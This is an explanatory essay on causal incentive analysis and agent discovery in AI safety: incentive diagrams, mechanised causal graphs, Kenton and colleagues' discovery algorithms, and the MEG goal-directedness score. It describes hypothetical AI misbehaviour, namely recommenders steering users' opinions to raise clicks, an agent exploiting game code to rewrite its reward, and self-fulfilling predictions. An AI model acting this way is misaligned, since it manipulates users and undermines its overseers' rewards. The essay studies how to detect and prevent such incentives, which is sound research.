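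Under the graphical test, X must lie on a directed path from the decision to the utility, or at the end of one. No choice of equations can produce the incentive without such a path, but when there is one, some equations produce the incentive and others may not. For example, if the ice were so slippery that the mouse ended up on either side with equal probability whichever way it chose, the path through its position would still exist, but the mouse would have no reason to prefer either direction.

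So a path is only a warning, while a missing path rules the incentive out, provided that the diagram is right. Designers can use missing paths to argue that a system is safe. Everitt and colleagues did this in 2019 for a system that earns reward for correct answers. If someone asks it about next week's share price, its answer may move the price, so it has an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions:

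answer → state of the world → reward

Stuart Armstrong proposed breaking this path with a coin toss. On heads, people read the answer but the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the system earns a reward for being correct. Neither case has a path from the answer through the world to the reward.

### What the diagram has to get right

The 2019 paper lists several assumptions behind this kind of analysis, including that the diagram is known and the agent is perfectly rational. It also warns that an agent's incentives often depend as much on its beliefs as on reality, so a diagram that correctly describes the world could still mislead if the agent believes something else.

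They say that the rough structure of an interaction is often known, or that a modeller can guess it with some confidence. Where the structure is less certain, they suggest repeating the analysis for several possible structures. This resembles Russell and colleagues' list of candidate models, but the results are easier to combine here. A cautious analyst would rule out an incentive only if none of the candidate diagrams contains the path. As in fairness research, though, the list may omit the true diagram.

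Observing a system may not reveal which diagram is correct. Everitt and colleagues show that two diagrams can have the same joint distribution but different incentives. Suppose that a recommender can show mild or provocative posts, that provocative posts always make users' opinions more extreme, and that users who see them always click more. The extreme opinions might cause the extra clicks, or the posts might cause both separately. The records would be identical in both cases, whatever policy the recommender followed, but the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinions only in the first. Finding out which case is true would require changing opinions without changing the posts.

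An unexpected route from the decision to the utility is harder to guard against. The 2019 paper mentions that players have made the game *Super Mario World* run arbitrary code by pressing the right sequence of buttons. An agent could in principle do the same to rewrite its own reward. Few people drawing a diagram of the game would have included an arrow from the buttons to the scoring rule. Without that arrow, the diagram shows no instrumental control incentive on the scoring rule, but it still shows an intervention incentive, because the agent would gain from changing the rule if it could. The intervention incentive, the older concept, overstates what an agent will try to do when the diagram is correct, but it is safer to use when the diagram may lack an arrow.

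### The recommender that predicts clicks

A recommender that earns utility from clicks has an obvious incentive problem:

post → user's later opinion → clicks

The user's later opinion lies on the path from the post to the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to shift it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues proposed replacing actual clicks with the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In the revised diagram, the post and the user model both have arrows to predicted clicks. The post still affects the user's later opinion, but no arrow leads from that opinion to the utility, so by the test there is no instrumental control incentive on opinions.

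Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how the engineers obtained the user model. Suppose that a moderate user clicks 5 times on a neutral feed. On a provocative feed, a user who stays moderate clicks 4 times, and one who becomes more extreme because of the feed clicks 8 times. If the provocative feed makes half of moderate users more extreme, those who start out moderate will click on it 6 times on average. A model trained on these records will predict 6 clicks for the provocative feed and 5 for the neutral one, so the recommender will choose the provocative feed.

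If people were harder to influence, and the provocative feed shifted only 10 percent of moderate users, the provocative feed would average 4.4 clicks, and a recommender using a model trained on the new records would choose the neutral feed. In this example, the recommender chooses the provocative feed only if that feed shifts more than a quarter of moderate users.

If the model instead predicted the clicks of users whose opinions stayed the same, it would always predict 4 clicks for the provocative feed, so the recommender would choose the neutral one no matter how easily people changed their minds.

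Both systems have the same diagram. Their utility is a prediction from a model that is already trained, so a change in this particular user's opinion can't affect it. Neither system has an instrumental control incentive, so the theorem behind the test is correct. The mistake is to conclude that a system without this incentive won't steer people's opinions.

The difference appears once we add mechanism variables. In the system trained on past clicks, they form a chain:

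how posts change opinions → how the model predicts clicks → how the system chooses posts

Kenton and colleagues interpret this chain as goal-directed influence because the system adapts to how its posts change people. Even if the system gains nothing from changing the current user's opinion, that user still gets a provocative feed because such feeds have changed other people. The redesign was meant to prevent this.

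Everitt and colleagues warned that the prediction must be about the original user and exclude the effects of earlier posts, and they suggested training the model on posts offered individually. Their diagram, however, can't express this condition. The same graph fits a system that meets the condition and one that doesn't, so checking every arrow wouldn't reveal the problem. This differs from a Markov equivalence class, in which several graphs fit the same data.

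### The learner with two parts

An actor-critic learner, a common design in reinforcement learning, has a critic that scores the available actions and an actor that chooses one. The action affects the state of the environment, which determines the reward. In Kenton and colleagues' model, the actor's utility is the critic's score for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(reward − score)², so the critic does best when its score for that action matches the reward.

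In a private communication in 2019, Paul Christiano reportedly questioned the reliability of incentive analysis because of an apparently reasonable diagram of an actor-critic system. The diagram treats the critic, but not the actor, as an agent. State and reward then don't lie on the directed path from the critic's scores to its utility, so the analysis implies that the system isn't trying to influence either, although in any practical sense it is trying to influence both.

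This result depends on leaving out the arrow from the critic's scores to the action. With that arrow, a path would run from the scores through the action, state and reward to the critic's utility, and the test would flag both variables. The explanation would still be odd, because the critic's goal is accuracy, not a high reward. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability and another always gives 3. A critic trained only for accuracy could score the first action 0 so that the actor would choose the second, whose reward the critic can predict exactly. Real actor-critic learners are supposed to find the action with the higher average reward, which here is the first.

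Treating the actor as the only agent doesn't help either, because its utility is the score of its action, and neither the state nor the reward lies on the path from the action to that score. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the actor still behaves as if it were trying to control the state and get more reward. If an action stopped producing reward, the critic would learn to score it lower and the actor would choose another. The actor responds to the environment through the critic's training, much as the recommender responds to people's suggestibility through the training of the user model.

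Kenton and colleagues give two diagrams that they consider accurate. The detailed one treats actor and critic as separate agents, so the single-agent test doesn't apply. The researchers say that a suitable concept for several agents would have to capture the joint influence of actor and critic. The coarser diagram uses only some of the variables and treats the system as one agent. The test finds an instrumental control incentive on both state and reward in this diagram, as one would expect.

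Awkwardly, the simpler diagram of the actor-critic learner gives the more useful answer, because adding the critic makes the incentive harder to find. In Kusner and colleagues' example of loan defaults, by contrast, adding intermediate steps showed where the unfairness entered. The test provides no way to decide how much detail to include.

### When can we trust the test?

Kenton and colleagues propose trusting graphical incentive analysis only when no mechanism outside the agent's decisions depends on another mechanism. The agent's decision rule may depend on how the world works, since adapting to the world is what makes something an agent. But the rule that produces the agent's utility, for example, must not change when another part of the system changes.

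The recommender trained on past clicks fails this condition because how its model predicts clicks depends on how posts change opinions. The diagram that treats the actor as the only agent also fails it. That diagram treats the critic as an ordinary part of the environment, but the critic's scores depend on how actions affect the state and the reward.

The detailed two-agent diagram satisfies the condition, because the actor's and the critic's rules both count as decision rules, but a single-agent test still can't analyse it. Everitt, Fox and colleagues use a slightly different condition, under which the single-decision test applies when no other mechanism adapts to the relevant intervention. This version also excludes cases where another agent's policy adapts, and it ignores dependencies irrelevant to the question.

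Kenton and colleagues say that the condition is often reasonable, since researchers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent. Their example is the effect of altitude on air temperature, which follows the same physical law in every country, whatever the country's altitude. But the assumption is much less plausible for systems with learned parts. For example, a reward model trained on human ratings depends on how people react to what they are rating. If some answers earn high ratings by changing the raters' minds, the reward model can give the agent an incentive to change minds, as the click model did.

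The condition also makes the method less simple. The 2019 approach was attractive because an analyst needed only the structure of the interaction. Now the analyst must also know how each part of the system came to work as it does, which an ordinary influence diagram doesn't show. Kenton and colleagues' discovery algorithm can in principle find these dependencies by experimenting on the mechanisms.

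Even experts can confuse the two kinds of dependence. In an earlier paper, Langlois and Everitt modelled agents whose actions a human could override, and drew an arrow from the override to the agent's policy. A reader could read this as meaning that the agent sees the override before acting. Kenton and colleagues redraw the arrow as a link between mechanisms, to show that the agent's policy adapts to how overrides work without the agent observing any particular override.

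### Has anyone extended the test?

Kenton and colleagues suggest that mechanised causal graphs might allow a more general test that handles dependent mechanisms, but leave this to future work. Later formal work has mostly built the restriction into its models. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), the added arrows between mechanisms point only into decision rules, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) keeps this convention.

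A modeller who follows it can't draw the click model as an ordinary variable that depends on how people change their minds. The modeller could instead treat the training of the click model as a decision by a second agent whose goal is accurate prediction. The recommender then resembles the actor-critic learner, and the single-agent test no longer applies.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to use the test when there are several decisions. An analyst can hold all but one decision fixed, or treat an agent's whole policy as a single decision. Holding the critic fixed hides the actor's influence on the state. Treating all the decisions as one works only if there is one agent, and it doesn't show which decision an incentive belongs to. The same authors report progress on the separate question of what information an agent would value when it makes several decisions.

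*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) suggests future work that combines mechanised graphs with incentive analysis to study agents that reason about their choices in different ways.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives complete graphical criteria for single decisions and also discusses settings with several decisions. The thesis adds the impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence helps the agent or is only a side effect. An analysis of impact incentives would probably flag users' opinions in both versions of the recommender, since the posts affect opinions in both. But to tell which version chooses posts because they change people's minds, an analyst would still need to know how the engineers trained the click model.

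## Can experiments reveal which parts of a system are agents?

An analyst who does not treat the actor in an actor-critic system as an agent infers the wrong incentives, so a test for which nodes are decisions would help. Kenton and colleagues propose one based on experiments. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

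The definition doesn't require anyone to know in advance who makes the decisions or what they want. The experiments are supposed to reveal both.

### Changing how the world works

To test for adaptation, an experimenter has to change how actions influence the world. Kenton and colleagues therefore give every ordinary variable its own mechanism variable, which fixes how it depends on its direct causes. Their mouse on the ice has three ordinary variables, so it also has three mechanism variables:

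- The mechanism of its position is p, the probability that it ends up where it meant to go (0.75).
- The mechanism of the cheese is q, the probability that the cheese is on the right (0.9).
- The mechanism of its direction is its decision rule.

A mechanised causal graph contains all six variables and the arrows between them. The mechanisms can form a cycle, because two players may each adapt to the other's strategy, but the ordinary variables can't. The idea comes from game theory. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, the modeller labels the decisions in advance and states how each agent chooses its rule. Kenton and colleagues remove the labels and try to recover them.

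Changing a variable is different from changing its mechanism. Suppose an experimenter puts the mouse in the middle square many times. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese once, the mouse has no chance to adapt and goes right as usual. If the experimenter changes the mechanism so that the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse can learn this and change its rule. Only the second experiment tests for agency. To measure the mouse's rule, the experimenter has to watch many rounds after the mouse has stopped learning.

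### When does the mouse turn around?

If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Going right is better than going left by

(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

With the original values this is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the difference between 0.7 and 0.3. The best direction therefore reverses when only one of the two probabilities crosses 0.5.

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | Best direction |
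|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |

Between the first two rows, only the cheese's usual location changes, and the mouse turns around. This reveals an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule. Between the first and third rows, only the ice changes, which reveals an arrow from the position's mechanism to the decision rule.

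The last two rows show how an experiment can miss an arrow. Changing both mechanisms at once leaves the mouse going right, and so does making the ice only slightly more slippery. A mouse that doesn't react to one change may still react to another, so the experimenter has to try many values.

### Finding the arrows

Kenton and colleagues call their basic procedure leave-one-out causal discovery:

1. Choose two variables, W and V, to find out whether W directly affects V.
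2. Fix all the other variables by intervention.
3. Set W to one value and then to another, and compare the distributions of V.
4. Draw an arrow from W to V if the distributions differ for any two values of W and any setting of the other variables.
5. Repeat this for every ordered pair.

Experimenters can separate direct from indirect influence by fixing the other variables. The mouse's direction affects whether it finds the cheese, but it has no effect when the experimenter fixes the mouse's position, so the causal graph has no arrow directly from direction to cheese.

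For the mouse, the procedure finds seven arrows. Two are in the original diagram, three each link a mechanism to its own variable, and two point from the other mechanisms into the decision rule. No arrow points from the decision rule to another mechanism, because forcing the mouse to go left changes neither the ice nor where the cheese usually is.

In the marble and switch example, which fits the same diagram, the two arrows into the decision rule would be missing because moving the switch wouldn't change which channel the marble takes. Kenton and colleagues work through a chain of this kind, X → Y → Z, and correctly find no agents in it.

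### Separating goals from means

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it wants only the cheese. To capture this, Kenton and colleagues mark some of the arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism is terminal if it passes two tests:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has stopped W from affecting anything else.
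- V's mechanism no longer responds after the experimenter has stopped V from affecting anything else.

The first test checks whether W matters for its own sake. If the mouse gets cheese with the same probability wherever it ends up, it has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, so the arrow from the ice fails the test. The arrow from the cheese passes because nothing in the model is downstream of the cheese.

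The second test checks whether V adapts because of its effects. If a gust of wind carries the mouse to a random square whichever way it sets off, moving the cheese no longer gives the mouse a reason to change direction. The arrow from the cheese therefore passes this test as well and is terminal. The experimenter has to make these changes to the mechanisms so that the mouse can learn about them.

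A ball on a slope shows why the second test is necessary. If someone tilts the slope the other way, the force on the ball reverses, which looks like adaptation. But the force would also reverse if a clamp held the ball in place, even though the force could then no longer affect where the ball went. The ball therefore fails the second test and doesn't count as an agent.

A second algorithm turns the labelled arrows into a game graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Every other variable is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect their mechanisms, directly or through those of other decisions and utilities. In the mouse example, the algorithm correctly identifies direction as the decision, cheese as the utility, and position as a chance variable. For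 the actor-critic learner, it finds two agents.

A third algorithm works in the opposite direction, taking a proposed game graph and predicting which arrows between mechanisms an experimenter should find. An analyst could use it to check an existing diagram, because one missing arrow would show that something is wrong.

### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms recover the true game graph under five assumptions. In plain words:

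1. If we link each decision to the utilities of the same agent that it can affect, every agent forms exactly one connected group, separate from the others, with at least one decision and one utility.
2. Agents always choose what is best for them, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
3. If several decision rules are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
4. Only decisions have terminal arrows into their mechanisms.
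5. The experimenter can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any way at all.

The theorem states that the resulting game graph has the right arrows, the right decisions and utilities, and the right grouping into agents.

The proof uses the fifth assumption to build an especially clear experiment. In the mouse example, the experimenter removes the ice (p = 1) and always puts the cheese on the right (q = 1), so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. The experimenter then always puts the cheese on the left (q = 0), and the mouse goes left. If the mouse's direction no longer affects its position, all directions are equally good, and the third assumption ensures that it doesn't change direction when the cheese moves.

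That third assumption may fail for real animals. A hungry mouse on a treadmill might still run towards the smell of cheese, even though running brings it no closer. The second test would then show that the mouse's direction responds to the cheese for some reason other than the direction's effects, so the method would classify the mouse with the ball.

The theorem depends heavily on the fourth assumption, that only decisions have terminal arrows into their mechanisms. The algorithm uses these arrows to identify decisions, so the theorem rules out false positives largely by assuming that there aren't any. It shows that the method can recover agents from a system that is already a game between perfect optimisers, but not that whatever the method flags in an arbitrary system is an agent.

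Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions, under which the algorithm will find a given decision but may flag other variables too. The model must include the agent's utility or a variable on the causal path to it, and this variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must be able to change which policy is best, and the agent must be able to respond. These conditions are much more realistic. A mouse that never learned about ice would violate the second assumption, but the algorithm could still detect it because it follows the cheese.

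### Two games the method gets wrong

Kenton and colleagues regard most of their assumptions as fairly benign, but they give two examples that break the first one.

In an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it doesn't know. The human makes two decisions, and the robot makes two decisions after watching what the human does. Both receive the same utility. Terminal arrows run from this utility's mechanism to all four decision rules, so the algorithm attributes all four decisions to a single agent. It identifies the arrows and the decisions correctly but can't distinguish the human's decisions from the robot's.

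This failure is awkward for safety research because the point of an assistance game is that the human knows something the robot has to find out. Kenton and colleagues suggest checking whether the decision rules in a group depend on each other in a loop, but they leave the details to future work. Such a loop shouldn't occur if the rules belong to one agent that remembers enough about its earlier decisions.

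The other example has two agents. Each agent's decision affects the other's utility, but one agent's decision doesn't affect its own. Suppose a café owner chooses the evening's music, and a customer decides whether to come. The music affects how much the customer enjoys the visit, and the customer's decision affects the owner's takings. But the music can't affect that evening's takings, because the customer decides before hearing it.

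Over many evenings, however, a café with good music will attract more customers. The owner's decision rule affects the customer's decision rule, which affects the takings. The algorithm does not detect this effect because it fixes the customer's rule while testing whether the owner responds to a change in the takings, and under a fixed rule every choice of music earns the same. The algorithm finds that the customer is an agent but labels the owner's music and takings as chance variables.

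The second and third assumptions also rule out the owner's strategy, since under them the owner must treat the customer's habits as given. Kenton and colleagues ask which agents would learn to use this kind of influence and how the algorithm could handle them. Such cases are probably common, because anything that interacts repeatedly with people who remember it could build a reputation.

### Is a thermostat an agent?

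Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination as an agent.

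They say much the same about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from rewards. Once training ends, the policy is frozen, and it generally won't change if its actions start to have different effects. If engineers retrained it in the new environment, they would get a different policy. So the training process counts as an agent, while the finished policy usually doesn't.

Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them, though having to include the creation process may seem inconvenient. For example, training on past clicks adapted the recommender to how people's opinions change.

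Other papers count different systems as agents. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also excludes thermostats because they can't adapt to changed outcomes, but it includes advanced robotic grippers, which adjust their behaviour if one of their parts becomes less responsive. The list of agents in *Agency from a causal perspective* includes bacteria, governments, reinforcement learning policies and the characters that language models play.

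Under the definition, a deployed system may count as an agent only together with its training. That is a reason to examine the training, but it doesn't show that the policy alone is safe. A frozen policy that competently pursues a goal in its training environment could do a lot of harm there without ever adapting to a new one.

### What counts as a mechanism?

Whether a frozen system counts as an agent also depends on where we draw the line between its policy and its observations. Suppose a mouse has learned to walk towards whichever side it sees the cheese on. If the cheese starts appearing mostly on the left, the mouse will usually go left. Its behaviour will have changed even though it still follows the same rule.

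In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use a mouse like this to argue that the distinction is arbitrary. In their example, the cheese's location affects both where the mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese. If a modeller treats all three as ordinary variables, the algorithm finds no agent. But the modeller could also call the location a mechanism, because it determines how getting the cheese depends on the mouse's direction. The mouse's response to the location then counts as adaptation, and the algorithm finds an agent in what is essentially the same causal model.

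This criticism carries some weight because MacDermott and Everitt also co-wrote the 2022 paper. They and their colleagues also object that the paper gives only a yes-or-no answer. They propose measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour in an ordinary causal model, which requires no separate mechanism variables.

Ryan Carey, who had worked with Everitt on agent incentives, made a related objection in a comment on the forum post where Kenton and colleagues announced their work. He wrote that to apply the definition to a physical system, one would need to know what counts as a policy, and which of the things that shape a policy count as representations of its influence on the world. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, whether an ant fights because it represents a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's beliefs about the battle must be. Carey doubted that such questions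 have objectively right answers, and thought the definition was more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than for identifying them.

Everitt agreed that the method relies on dividing up the variables but replied that repeated interactions provide a natural division. An appendix to the paper shows this for a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines:

1. Draw two rounds, each with a choice, a reward and their mechanisms. The program's rule in round two depends on what it chose and won in round one.
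2. Remove the choice and reward of round one from the graph. The path that ran through them becomes a direct arrow from the machines' payout rates in round one to the program's rule in round two.
3. Merge the payout mechanisms of the two rounds into one, and do the same with the program's rules.

The resulting graph has a terminal arrow from the payout rates to the program's rule, so the program is an agent. The modeller did not have to decide what counts as adaptation, because that follows from how one round affects the next.

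Everitt answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, just as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The same applies to the ant. Everitt hoped to develop a concept of "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned or evolving again. This would include humans but probably not the ant.

Everitt's reply works well if it is obvious what a round is, but often it isn't. Suppose a language model with frozen weights is doing a long task on a computer. Partway through, it reads that a command now does the opposite of what it used to, and it stops using that command. If a round is the whole task, the model's policy is a fixed rule from text to actions, and the model hasn't adapted. If a round is a single action, the model has learned from earlier rounds and changed its rule, so it counts as an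 agent even without its training process.

The second description seems closer to what people mean by an agent. But nothing in the algorithm favours it, and a modeller who chose the first would reach the opposite conclusion from the same experiments.

### Different variables, different agents

The choice of ordinary variables matters too. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint affects the thermometer, which affects whether its readings are correct.

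| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The thermometer is a means to an end in the first model, a decision in the second and a goal in the third. Kenton and colleagues consider all three reasonable. The designer chooses a blueprint to get correct readings, but we may also say that a company decided to make a certain thermometer, or that a blueprint is meant to produce the right kind of thermometer.

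This causes trouble for incentive analysis, though it is fine in ordinary speech. In the first model, the test for an instrumental control incentive would find one on the thermometer, as a means to correct readings. In the second model, the thermometer is itself the choice, so the test doesn't apply. Two analysts who omit different variables could therefore both apply the algorithm correctly and still disagree about which variables are an AI system's goals and which are only means to them.

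In a reply to a question about computing costs, Kenton expected that merging variables would not change whether a model contains an agent, although it can change how many agents there are and which variables are decisions. Kenton had no results to support this, and it can't always be true. If a model contains only the blueprint, the blueprint has nothing to affect, so the model no longer contains an agent.

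The paper's advice on choosing variables is sensible but demanding. The variables should represent things we care about, and it should be clear how to measure and change both them and their mechanisms. For a content recommender, this means being able to change how people's opinions respond to posts, which nobody can do at will with real people.

### Has anyone discovered an agent this way?

Kenton and colleagues describe their method as discovering agents "from empirical data". *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which reproduces the abstract of the 2023 journal version, adds "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The algorithm also requires unusually rich data, namely the distribution of every variable under every combination of interventions on the others, including interventions on the mechanisms.

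The researchers worked out every example in the paper, including the mouse, by reasoning about how the system would respond rather than by collecting such data in experiments. Nobody appears to have run the algorithm on a trained AI system since, and MacDermott and colleagues describe it as theoretical rather than practical.

Running time is one obstacle. When a forum reader asked about it, Kenton estimated that it grows with the square of the number of variables, but noted that this wasn't a detailed analysis. The number of pairs of variables grows at that rate, but ruling out an arrow between two variables means trying every setting of all the others. With 20 variables that have two values each, there are 380 ordered pairs and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 settings for each pair, or about 100 million comparisons in the worst case. If some of the variables are mechanisms, a single comparison may require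 retraining the system and watching it for many rounds. Kenton and colleagues mention faster discovery algorithms, which need further assumptions, and think their approach is most promising in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run.

Observation alone would be easier still, but Kenton and colleagues leave open when it could work. If the ice and the cheese's usual location never change, the mouse goes right every time, and so would a marble on a track that leads right. Watching them would not reveal which one would turn around if those conditions changed. An observer would need the environment to vary by itself, and would then have to rule out hidden causes that affect both the environment and the behaviour.

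*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* tries to find agents in recorded data by looking for boundaries instead of adaptation. The boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of inputs and outputs that separates an agent's internal state from its surroundings. Once we know the inputs and outputs, learning about the internal state tells us nothing more about the surroundings, and vice versa. The program groups statistically related variables and tests whether each group has such a boundary, within a small tolerance. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups.

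The author tried this on simulations of simple controllers in a shared environment. Controllers that interacted or shared resources quickly merged into one agent. Several separate solar panels that responded to sunlight in the same way were also identified as a single agent. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a panel with a fixed control rule wouldn't be an agent without its designers. The author notes that interventions like theirs would help determine the causal structure, but considers them beyond the scope of the project.

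Recent theory still defines agents by how they adapt, but without a procedure for discovering them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map from changes in the environment to policies, and calls it robustly capable if its policy is optimal after every such change. The definition starts from a causal influence diagram in which the modeller has already marked which variables are decisions.

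This would probably not trouble Everitt, who wrote in the same forum discussion that the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts such as influence, incentives and agency, and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". The recommender and actor-critic examples support this view to some extent, since asking what would happen if the world worked differently exposed mistakes in both diagrams without an experiment.

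However, a thought experiment is only as reliable as the modeller's guess about how the system would respond. This is easy to guess for a mouse that wants cheese, but we often don't know whether a large trained model would adapt to a given change, and only a real experiment could correct a wrong guess.

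## What can behaviour alone reveal about an agent's goals?

Experiments on mechanisms are hard to run on large trained models, so some researchers instead measure how well a goal would predict the behaviour a system already shows. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we may treat something as having beliefs and goals when this helps us predict its behaviour.

### Agent or device?

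Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate how likely a system is to be an agent rather than a device, given its behaviour. In their setup, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and an observer compares two explanations of its path. A device picks each move from a fixed table, using only its last move and the kind of square in front of it. An agent takes the best route to one of the balloons, apart from occasional mistakes. The observer starts with even odds and updates them with Bayes' rule.

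When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the device explanation was more probable by much larger factors. Neither explanation fitted a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps, though the device explanation fitted slightly better and ended with a probability of 0.92.

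Whether an observer judges something to be an agent can depend on which explanations the observer considers. In one test, a triangle changed its target partway. An observer who assumed a fixed goal would have called it a device, while one who allowed for changes of goal would have been almost certain that it was an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe their probability that a system is an agent as subjective.

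### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott and colleagues replace the choice between two explanations with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Their mouse has no ice to deal with. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse sees where it is before moving. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time. The calculation has three steps:

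1. Propose a goal, such as a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every average utility that a mouse could achieve, construct a model mouse that achieves it but otherwise behaves as randomly as possible.
3. Find the model mouse that best predicts the real one, and measure how much better it does than random guessing.

The randomness in step 2 keeps the model from assuming anything about the mouse except its goal and how good it is at pursuing it. When there is only one decision, the model mouse chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). If β is zero, it is equally likely to choose any option, and as β grows, it chooses the better option more reliably.

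The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG(π) = max over π* of E[Σ (log π*(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/n))],

where π* ranges over the model policies, the sum covers all the agent's decisions D, and n is the number of options in each. The average is over what the real policy does.

The best model of this mouse also gives the cheese a probability of 80 percent, which requires β = log 2. The average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

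MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties:

- Adding a constant to the utility, or multiplying it by any number except zero, leaves the score unchanged.
- Random behaviour scores zero. The maximum is the sum of log n over all decisions, and a policy reaches it if it is the only optimal one or the only worst one.
- An agent scores zero for any utility that its decisions can't affect.

Oddly, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19, although the researchers note that one could make this score negative. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions. Ten choices between left and right allow a score of up to 6.9, so a high score may only mean that the task was long. The researchers interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the policy is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random.

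MEG doesn't require mechanism variables, but it can't detect some differences that the binary test for agents could. For example, in matching diagrams, a mouse that always goes right and a marble that always rolls right both score 0.69.

### When nobody knows the goal

Researchers often have no specific goal to test for. For example, they may suspect that a recommender is trying to influence its users' opinions without knowing in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues handle this with a family of causal influence diagrams that differ only in how the utility depends on its direct causes. The score is the highest that any utility function in the family achieves. If the mouse's goal concerns only whether it gets the cheese, there are three cases to try: it likes cheese, dislikes it or doesn't care. Every other utility function is a rescaled version of one of these.

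This resembles Russell and colleagues' list of candidate models, but it covers only uncertainty about the goal. The diagrams all have the same arrows, decisions and probabilities, and differ only in their utility functions. If the researcher has left out an arrow from posts to opinions, changing the utility function will not add it.

The researcher doesn't have to draw the causal graph if the task is a Markov decision process, a common type of task in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. But the researcher must still be able to run other policies in the environment, so recordings of the agent are not enough.

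The goal-directedness score also depends on which variables the researcher allows the goal to concern. If the goal may concern the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because we can always attribute to the agent the goal of doing exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

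They also prove that if a set of variables carries all of the agent's influence on some later variable, the agent scores at least as high for that set as for the later variable. In the original example with ice, the mouse affects the cheese only through its position. A mouse that always goes right therefore scores 0.69 for both position and cheese, and researchers can't tell from the score which it wants, though they could with Kenton and colleagues' experiments. The theorem is still useful, because an agent with a goal for next week must also appear goal-directed about tomorrow, provided that it can affect next week only through tomorrow's variables. Researchers therefore don't have to watch it until next week.

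### Testing the score beside a cliff

The researchers tried their method on a 4 × 10 grid. The agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without stepping into the cliff between them, and wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. They took a policy optimal for this goal and added random moves. They then calculated one score for the real goal and another for the best goal a small neural network could find.

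| Chance of a random move | Score for the real goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should. But the policy in the first row scores ten times as high for some other goal as for the goal it pursues. One likely reason is that the model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this agent moves at random just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. Someone who trusted the higher score would misidentify the agent's goal.

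In a second experiment, the policies were optimal and the goal grew from one square to four. The score for the real goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising to 18.9. A larger target is easier to hit by luck, so hitting it is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best goal found stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares and the network learned those as the goal. With a one-square goal, the network's best score (34.3) was below the score for the real goal (37.8). The search can therefore miss good explanations, so its result is only a lower bound.

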